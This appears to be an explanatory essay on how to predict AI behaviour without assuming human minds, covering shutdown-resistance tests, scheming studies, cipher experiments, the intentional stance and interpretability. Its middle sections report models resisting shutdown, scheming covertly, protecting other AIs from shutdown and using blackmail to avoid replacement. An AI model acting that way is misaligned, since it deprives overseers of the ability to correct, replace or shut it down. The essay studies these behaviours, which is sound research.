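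Thorstad objects that Thornley's theorem leaves out the information an agent gets from a shutdown request. Suppose a controller cares about people's safety and thinks there is a 1% chance that it is doing serious harm, perhaps because of a faulty sensor. Engineers would order a shutdown in 90% of cases where it was doing harm and in 1% of cases where it wasn't. The order then raises the probability of harm from 1% to about 48%, which may be an excellent reason to stop. A controller that cared only about delay could reach the same estimate and ignore it.

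Developers might also train a system to have no preference about how long it runs. Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained small agents to collect coins on a grid. In one illustration, the game lasts two steps, but pressing a button extends it to five. An ordinary agent presses the button to have time to collect both coins. The agents that Cullen and colleagues trained choose at random between the short game and the long one, then collect as many coins as they can in the time available. An agent can therefore be competent without trying to prolong its operation, though it will collect fewer coins on average. Thorstad argues that this loss could become very large in tasks where extra time is valuable.

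### The space of possible minds

Another argument for expecting AI to be alien is that many kinds of mind are possible. Karpathy calls animal intelligence a single point, or a little cloud, in a large space of possible intelligences. If human minds occupy only a tiny part of that space, an artificial mind may seem almost certain to fall outside that part and be indifferent to what people care about.

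The space of possible minds is so large that we shouldn't assume a machine will have human motives, but developers don't pick minds from it at random. Nearly all of the 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible answers that Heylighen counted are gibberish, so if we reasoned only from that number, we would expect a chatbot to produce gibberish. It produces sentences because training made some sequences of words enormously more likely than others. To predict what an AI will be like, we need to know how likely training is to produce each kind of mind, and we can't learn that by counting the possibilities.

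One mathematical argument about shutdown has a similar weakness. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár imagined an agent in a new situation, where it can either shut down or move to states it never visited in training. They assumed it was equally likely to have learned any set of rewards that would have made it perform perfectly in training. They also considered an agent that cares about the distant future almost as much as the present. If there are nine states it could keep returning to, besides shutdown, each of the ten options is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the agent prefers shutdown one time in ten.

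Thorstad objects to the assumption that every option is equally likely. Someone who finds an unattended albino snake could steal it, kill it or use it to frighten children, but adding to this list hardly makes a decent person less likely to walk away. People apply what they learned about theft in other situations to the snake. Language models also carry over what they learn, so one that has learned to respect ordinary shutdown requests will probably respect an unfamiliar one.

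This shows that equal likelihood is a poor assumption for such models, but it doesn't show that the real likelihoods favour shutdown. A good training score wouldn't show that either, as in the red exit example. Training on human text probably makes human-like characters more likely than a random choice would, but that wouldn't guarantee safety, since some humans are tyrants.

### Why did models resist shutdown?

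In the best-known shutdown test, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models were warned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, still answered later problems in 88% to 95% of runs.

When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown requests, the rate of shutdown resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% with a clearer version of the instruction, and fell to 2% only when the researchers told it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

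Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* supports the view that the models were confused about what they were supposed to do. The team read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning in the same test and found that it treated the maths problems as its main task and often took the shutdown warning to be part of a puzzle. Once the team made clear in the prompt that shutdown came first, Gemini, o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, stopped resisting. Thorstad reports that resistance also disappeared when the researchers explained that they were shutting the model down because a more capable system would replace it, an explanation that would be unlikely to reassure a model that was afraid of dying.

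However, the team did not rule out that the models had some preference for staying on. They concluded only that the models' preference for following instructions was much stronger and that this test was a poor way to look for anything else. A commenter on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* objects that the original permission to shut down was hardly ambiguous. Someone told to let another person take her pen during a maths quiz wouldn't normally hide it.

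Another reading is that training taught the models to pursue goals and that they treated shutdown as an obstacle. In the comments, a member of the DeepMind team distinguishes a model that resists because shutdown would interrupt its current task from one that seeks to preserve itself in every task. He thinks the experiment shows only the first kind of resistance. His critic replies that instrumental convergence already predicts that kind, since a model could rediscover the value of staying on whenever it gets a new goal. They disagree mainly about control. If developers can reliably add an instruction that overrides the goal, the first kind of resistance is fairly easy to stop. The critic doubts that developers can foresee every harmful action they would need to forbid.

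*SchemeArena* (2026) tested how much an explicit goal affects scheming, the covert pursuit of aims that overseers don't want, in four models. Giving the models a long-term goal raised the rate of scheming to between about 74% and 81%. Without a goal, pressure or any instruction to scheme, it was about 22% to 32%. This fits the first premise of the convergence argument, but also a simpler explanation, that the models were following the goal in their prompt, though that doesn't explain the scheming without a goal. In *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, Kahn (2026) reports for Fortune that Google DeepMind researchers similarly found in March 2026 that scheming for self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts didn't stress the importance of the goal. Companies hardly ever use such language in their prompts.

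The models may also have been imitating the many stories in which machines refuse to die. Kahn describes an experiment that fits this explanation better than the others. Researchers at two University of California campuses gave seven models routine work that would lead to another AI being shut down. The prompts didn't ask the models to protect the other AI or stress the importance of their own task, but all seven protected it at least some of the time. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 99.7% of trials when its past interactions with the other model had been good.

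Instrumental convergence doesn't easily explain why the models protected other AIs, because doing so didn't help with the assigned task. The models may have learned this behavior from human writing, where loyalty to a colleague is a very common theme. Gemini 3 Pro blocked its own shutdown in 31% of trials when another AI was present and in 1% when it was alone. Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that its own shutdown would make the other AI "lose its partner". Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused the work and called the shutdown unethical, which suggests that some models may have extended their safety training about harming people to machines. Dawn Song, who led the research, says her team doesn't know why the models did it, and the paper also lists a genuine motive for preservation as possible.

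Confused instructions explain the maths test best, but they don't explain every case. In an Anthropic experiment quoted in the comments on the DeepMind post, most models used blackmail to avoid being replaced, even though they had no assigned goal and the replacement would have had the same priorities. Some models reasoned that self-preservation was critical, while others reasoned that what the company had told them about the replacement might be untrue. Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes.

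### Lessons from the ape-language studies

Some researchers think people who study scheming in AI are projecting human motives onto it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Many scientists thought people would soon be able to converse with animals.

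The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped for the same from his chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, but he recorded and counted Nim's signs instead of relying on the best examples. He found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted many of them. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs that repeated his request for an orange, with almost no grammar. Nim had apparently learned that signing a lot brought food.

Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in research on scheming. People repeat striking stories without their context. Many have heard that GPT-4 deceived a worker it had hired through the website TaskRabbit, but few know that a researcher suggested the website and did the browsing. They also find that studies often lack a comparison that could rule out a more ordinary explanation. In one study, researchers told models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and the models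 did so, which may show only that models follow instructions.

They also say that a frightening story can make ordinary behaviour look sinister. A model told both to finish its problems and to shut down may waver between the two instructions. A model told to recommend one dessert might waver in the same way after learning that another was better, but nobody would see that as a threat to humanity. Finally, they criticise words that assume a human mind. One well-known paper uses forms of "pretend" 137 times, although it is unclear what pretending means for a system that can play many characters and may have no identity of its own.

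The dessert comparison would make a useful experiment. If a model resisted shutdown much more often than it ignored the better dessert, contradictory instructions alone couldn't explain the difference. However, the result wouldn't show whether the model was pursuing a goal or imitating a story.

Summerfield and colleagues leave open the possibility that AI could scheme, and they answer several objections to their comparison with chimpanzee research. They accept that AI models are getting more capable every few months, as chimpanzees were not, and that researchers may sometimes need to publish a warning before they have run every control. A single striking example can show that a behavior is possible, but not how often it happens or why.

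Later work has met some of their demands. *SchemeArena* compares the same models with and without a goal, and DeepMind changed the shutdown instructions to test a mundane explanation, which turned out to be largely right. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents in a real security incident seemed driven mainly by understanding how they were scored. That motive resembles Karpathy's "urge to guess" more than a desire for power.

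Another objection is that a model that can scheme is dangerous even if it never does so unprompted. Summerfield and colleagues agree that there is some risk, but think it is much smaller because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. But the risk depends on who gives the instructions. A model with no desire for power could still help a user gain it, and people can fear that without projecting human motives onto the machine.

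## How can one predict a machine without assuming that it is human?

A person who stops assuming that machines think like people still needs a way to predict them. Most children can solve a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?", and the reader decodes it by moving each letter back one place. A person who can undo shifts of 1 and 3 can also undo a shift of 2. But *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and only 2% with a shift of 2.

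### Reasoning from the training objective

McCoy and colleagues had predicted this kind of failure from how developers train language models. Biologists make similar predictions about birds. Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds a year and must find them months later, so we would expect them to have better spatial memory than related birds that depend less on buried food, and experiments show that they do. A language model spends most of its training predicting internet text. It gets more practice at tasks that are common in that text, so it should do better at them than at rare tasks that are no harder. The most common shifts online are 1, 3 and 13. Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and people in forums use 13 to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with these three shifts and fewer than 3% with any other.

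They also predicted that a model would do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood shouldn't matter. The argument uses Bayes' rule:

P(answer | message) ∝ P(message | answer) × P(answer)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". P(message | answer) measures how well an answer fits the coded letters, and P(answer) is how likely people are to write that answer at all. A perfect decoder could ignore P(answer), because only one answer fits the letters, but a neural network is rarely completely certain.

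Suppose the correct answer is "he ate the hat", and a model is slightly unsure of the last letter. Its reading of the code favours "hat" over "ham" by 9 to 1, but people write "he ate the ham" 20 times as often. The combined odds are 9 to 20, so the model gives the right answer a probability of only 31%. If it decoded letters more reliably, and its reading favoured "hat" by 999 to 1, the probability would be 98%. The bias towards common phrases should therefore shrink as a model improves at the task, but not disappear.

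GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences in a shift cipher with a shift of 13, but only 13% of scrambled ones such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" Many of its mistakes were fluent English. With a shift of 12, for example, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

The same reasoning works for other tasks. GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse order, which people mention far less often. It sorted numbers about equally well in ascending and descending order, which are about equally common in text, so it had no general difficulty with sorting backwards. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) give the example of counting the letters in a list in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*. GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and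 17% when it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. Ku and colleagues recommend starting from the training objective because people wrote it and so understand it much better than the network it produces.

Reasoning models, which are newer than GPT-4, get further training that rewards correct solutions. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's o1. On most tasks, o1 did about as well on rare versions as on common ones, unless the researchers made the tasks harder. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost perfectly, but generated far more reasoning than when it used the first letters. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports that the output of another reasoning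 model, DeepSeek-R1, decoded a cipher correctly but repeatedly called the answer into question because it "does not make sense in English".

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested newer models on programming languages that hardly anyone writes, such as Brainfuck, which has only eight commands, and Shakespeare, whose programs look like plays. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python or JavaScript, but no model solved more than about 11% of the same problems in any rare language. However, the inventors of these languages made them difficult on purpose, so the low scores could reflect difficulty as well as rarity. As *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) explains, shift ciphers separate the two better, because a shift can be common in text and still take many steps to undo.

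A forecast based on those scores would have looked very wrong three months later. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) let models edit files and run programs as they worked. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems in four of the languages, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 87%. For Brainfuck, the models often wrote a Python program that generated the Brainfuck code. When the researchers banned this, GPT-5.4's score in Brainfuck fell from 79 problems to 29, and Opus's from 64 to 27. The models still did best in a familiar language, but tools let them turn an unfamiliar task into a familiar one. Rarity also didn't determine which languages were hardest. Whitespace, a language written entirely in spaces, tabs and line breaks, is rarer than Brainfuck, but Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 81% of the problems in Whitespace and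 5% in Brainfuck.

McCoy and colleagues claim that some tasks are harder for language models than others, not that models can't do them. These comparisons require knowledge of the training data, which companies rarely publish, so the researchers estimated frequencies from public collections of text. In those collections a cipher shift of 13 is by far the most common, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues also attribute o1's improvement to its training in reasoning and its remaining weaknesses to text prediction. That is plausible, but two opposing pressures can explain almost any result unless someone specifies beforehand which will be stronger.

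### Treating a system as if it had beliefs

An observer can use Dennett's intentional stance, which Chen and colleagues used for their companion video, without knowing how a system was trained. The observer works out what the system ought to believe, given its information, and want, given its job, then predicts that it will act accordingly. One of Dennett's examples was a chess computer. Someone who has never seen its program can predict that it will move its queen out of danger by reasoning that it "knows" the queen is under attack and "wants" to win.

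A prediction that Deep Blue will defend its king can be correct even if the computer feels nothing. Dennett held that a system really does have beliefs if treating it as having beliefs and goals predicts its behaviour reliably and in enough detail. Critics reply that real belief requires something more. Neither view requires a chess computer to enjoy winning.

The stance works best when a system is good at its job and too complicated to follow in detail. Nobody can work out from billions of weights what a coding assistant will do next, but one can reasonably predict that it will look for a bug by opening the file named in the error message. A mechanical description predicts better when the mechanism is simple or the system does its job badly. The max pressure controller's formula correctly predicts that the lone car on the side street will wait, while someone who thinks the controller wants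 to reduce total delay would expect it to let the car out. The stance also gives the wrong prediction for GPT-4's ciphers, since a system that knew how to shift letters and wanted the right answer would not fail at a shift of 2.

An observer can explain away almost any failed prediction by changing the beliefs or desires they attribute to a machine. If a navigation app sends a driver down a closed road, the observer can say that it believed the road was open or that it wanted to avoid traffic. To prevent this, researchers can estimate a belief from one kind of behaviour and use it to predict another. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) describes a test of this kind. For each case, a model reports a probability in three formats and makes thirteen yes-or-no decisions. The researchers use the reports to predict the decisions, then the decisions to predict the reports. If a model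 put the chance of a storm at 90% but told a sailor to set out, although it normally advises caution, its stated belief would be a poor guide to its advice.

### Controls from animal psychology

Psychologists who study animals have long had to choose between several explanations of the same behaviour. In the early 1900s, a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with his hoof. When the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask Hans questions they couldn't answer themselves, the horse usually failed. Hans had been watching for small, unconscious movements that people made when he reached the right number.

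In 1894 the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan published the rule now called Morgan's canon, which is to prefer the simplest mental process that is sufficient to explain a behaviour. GPT-4 succeeds at shifting letters by 13 places, and under the canon we should assume that it has memorised which letter replaces which before we credit it with a general method for shifting letters. Its failure at a shift of 2 supports this assumption.

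The primatologist Frans de Waal objects that the canon leads to "anthropodenial", the underestimation of animals' abilities. The philosophers Elliott Sober and Simon Fitzpatrick would replace the canon with a demand for evidence. They think researchers who can't yet tell which of two explanations is right should say so and look for a test to distinguish them, instead of choosing the simpler one by default. Dacey agrees but thinks this isn't enough, because the same bias can affect how much evidence seems sufficient.

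Machines make the canon even harder to apply because it isn't clear which processes are simple for them. A child would find it much easier to count two places along the alphabet than to memorise a separate table for every shift, but the reverse may be true for a neural network. The default can also go out of date. o1 decoded ordinary sentences about as well with a shift of 12 as with a shift of 13, so familiarity with common ciphers no longer explained its success. Sober and Fitzpatrick's advice is therefore better suited to machines, provided that researchers run the test.

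### When a test is unfair to a machine

Psychologists distinguish performance from competence because a student can pass an exam by cheating, or fail it out of anxiety despite knowing the subject well. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success, and competence as the system's capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They complain that people are quick to say that a language model passed a test without real competence, but seldom consider that a model that failed might have had it.

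They call this neglect auxiliary oversight and describe several things that can hide a competence. The test may require some other skill, or the model may have too little room to work out the answer. A model that has to answer at once may fail a problem it can solve by writing out the steps.

A grammar test shows how this can make a comparison unfair. In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", the verb "are" has to agree with "keys", although two other nouns come between them. Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people handled difficult sentences like this better than language models did. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had received none. Andrew Lampinen added a few examples to the models' prompt. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with more layers than the people had faced.

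The answer format can also hide a model's competence. In a typical false-belief test, Sally puts a ball in a basket, somebody moves it to a box while she is away, and the model must say where she will look for it. A model that has only been pretrained may not follow an instruction to answer A or B. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it may still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to different continuations. Researchers could compare its probabilities for "basket" and "box" after "Sally will look in the".

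Millière and Rathkopf also describe mechanistic chauvinism, which means dismissing a successful method because people don't use it. A model that adds without carrying the 1 may still be competent at addition if its method works on new sums. The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for a related bias, in which critics judge machines against an exaggerated picture of human ability. As *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) explains, they may expect a network to make almost no grammatical mistakes but excuse the mistakes people make.

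These are good criticisms, but people could also use them to excuse any failure. In one kind of puzzle, ABC becomes ABD, and changing MNO in the same way gives MNP. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found that language models did worse on such puzzles with a shuffled alphabet, and took this as evidence that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version also requires counting, which the models did badly without a tool. People have to keep track of the new order too, so it is debatable whether doing so is a separate skill or part of the reasoning.

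A researcher can test the excuse by changing only the suspected obstacle. If a model solves the shuffled puzzles once it has a counting tool, and still fails when it has the tool but no way to see the analogy, counting was probably the problem. Performance matters more, however, to the stockroom manager who wants to know how many boxes she has, because an ability to count is useless to her if it appears only with a prompt she never uses.

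### Looking inside the system

A model's own account of its reasoning may not describe what happened, as when Claude said that it had carried the 1. Interpretability research, which studies a network's internal activity, can sometimes find what the account leaves out. In an experiment in *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), the language model Kimi K2.5 had to add numbers without writing out any reasoning, but could produce meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, before its answer. The filler improved its accuracy if it came after the question but not if it came before. The researchers used the logit lens, which translates activity partway through the network into the words it would produce if processing stopped there. They found the two numbers at different dots and the sum in the later layers.

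Examining the inside of a network can also reveal a competence before its answers do. Millière and Rathkopf cite work by Neel Nanda and colleagues on small networks that learned a kind of clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2. Partway through training, a network had developed a general method, but memorised answers still interfered with it, so the network did badly on new sums. Its scores rose once further training had removed the memorised answers. A researcher who had found the method before then could have predicted the improvement, even though someone judging only by the answers would have concluded that the network had learned nothing general.

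However, a pattern that researchers find in a network may have little effect on what the network does, and they may give it a flattering human name. They can check its effect by changing the pattern, as Anthropic's researchers did with the "desperate" vector. This takes skill and access to the weights, so most users of a commercial model can't do it, but they can still test the model's answers on the kind of work they want it to do.

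### Should people avoid human words?

Some writers think people would judge machines better if they stopped describing them in human terms. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) advises lawmakers to use verbs such as "classify", "score" and "rank", and to keep "decide" for people and institutions. Instead of "AI verifies identity", a law could say that a named contractor uses a face-matching program with a specified threshold, which makes it clear who is responsible if the program rejects the wrong person. A contract that asks for a system to "see an apple" is less useful than one that specifies the lighting and the acceptable error rate.

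This is good advice for laws and contracts, but it is less convincing as a rule for describing how a system behaves. Brookings also states that AI systems have no intent or understanding, which is part of what researchers are trying to find out. Technical verbs can mislead too. "The system detects fraud" suggests that the people it flags are guilty. A ban on human words would also make some useful predictions very clumsy. A researcher who reads that "the model recognised that it was in a test" can see what to change in the next experiment, but might not see it from a description of the network's activity.

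Freire and colleagues instead recommend describing each capacity separately, in terms that match the evidence for it. For example, "the assistant remembers you" could mean that it has the current conversation in its prompt, that it can look up notes from earlier ones, or that training on those conversations has changed its weights. A user who knows which of these is true can predict what information the assistant will have tomorrow. Similarly, "the model wants to survive" could become "the model kept working after a shutdown warning in nine runs out of ten, but stopped when its instructions gave shutdown priority". This is longer, but an engineer can use it to decide what to try. The approach allows human words as long as somebody can say what the system would do differently if they were false.

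There is little direct evidence that better wording leads to better predictions. Chen and colleagues' machine video made people less likely to rely on a model's contradictory answers, but people can rely on a model less without knowing when it will be wrong. Dreyfuss and Raux came closer to measuring whether people know this. More of their participants learned when to use the AI if it looked like a black box than if it had a name and typed like a chatbot. But they changed how the AI was presented, not the words people used to describe it.

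Research on racial bias suggests that examples may work better than warnings. Dacey cites an experiment in which seeing pictures of admired black people and disliked white people reduced measured bias, even a day later. The equivalent for AI might be showing people that a model decoded a cipher with a shift of 3 but failed at one with a shift of 2. The effect might not carry over to machines, and such examples could easily make people too wary. Parents who saw the strangest mistakes of Dewey, a mostly helpful chatbot, became less willing to use it. People would probably need to see surprising successes as well, preferably on tasks like their own.
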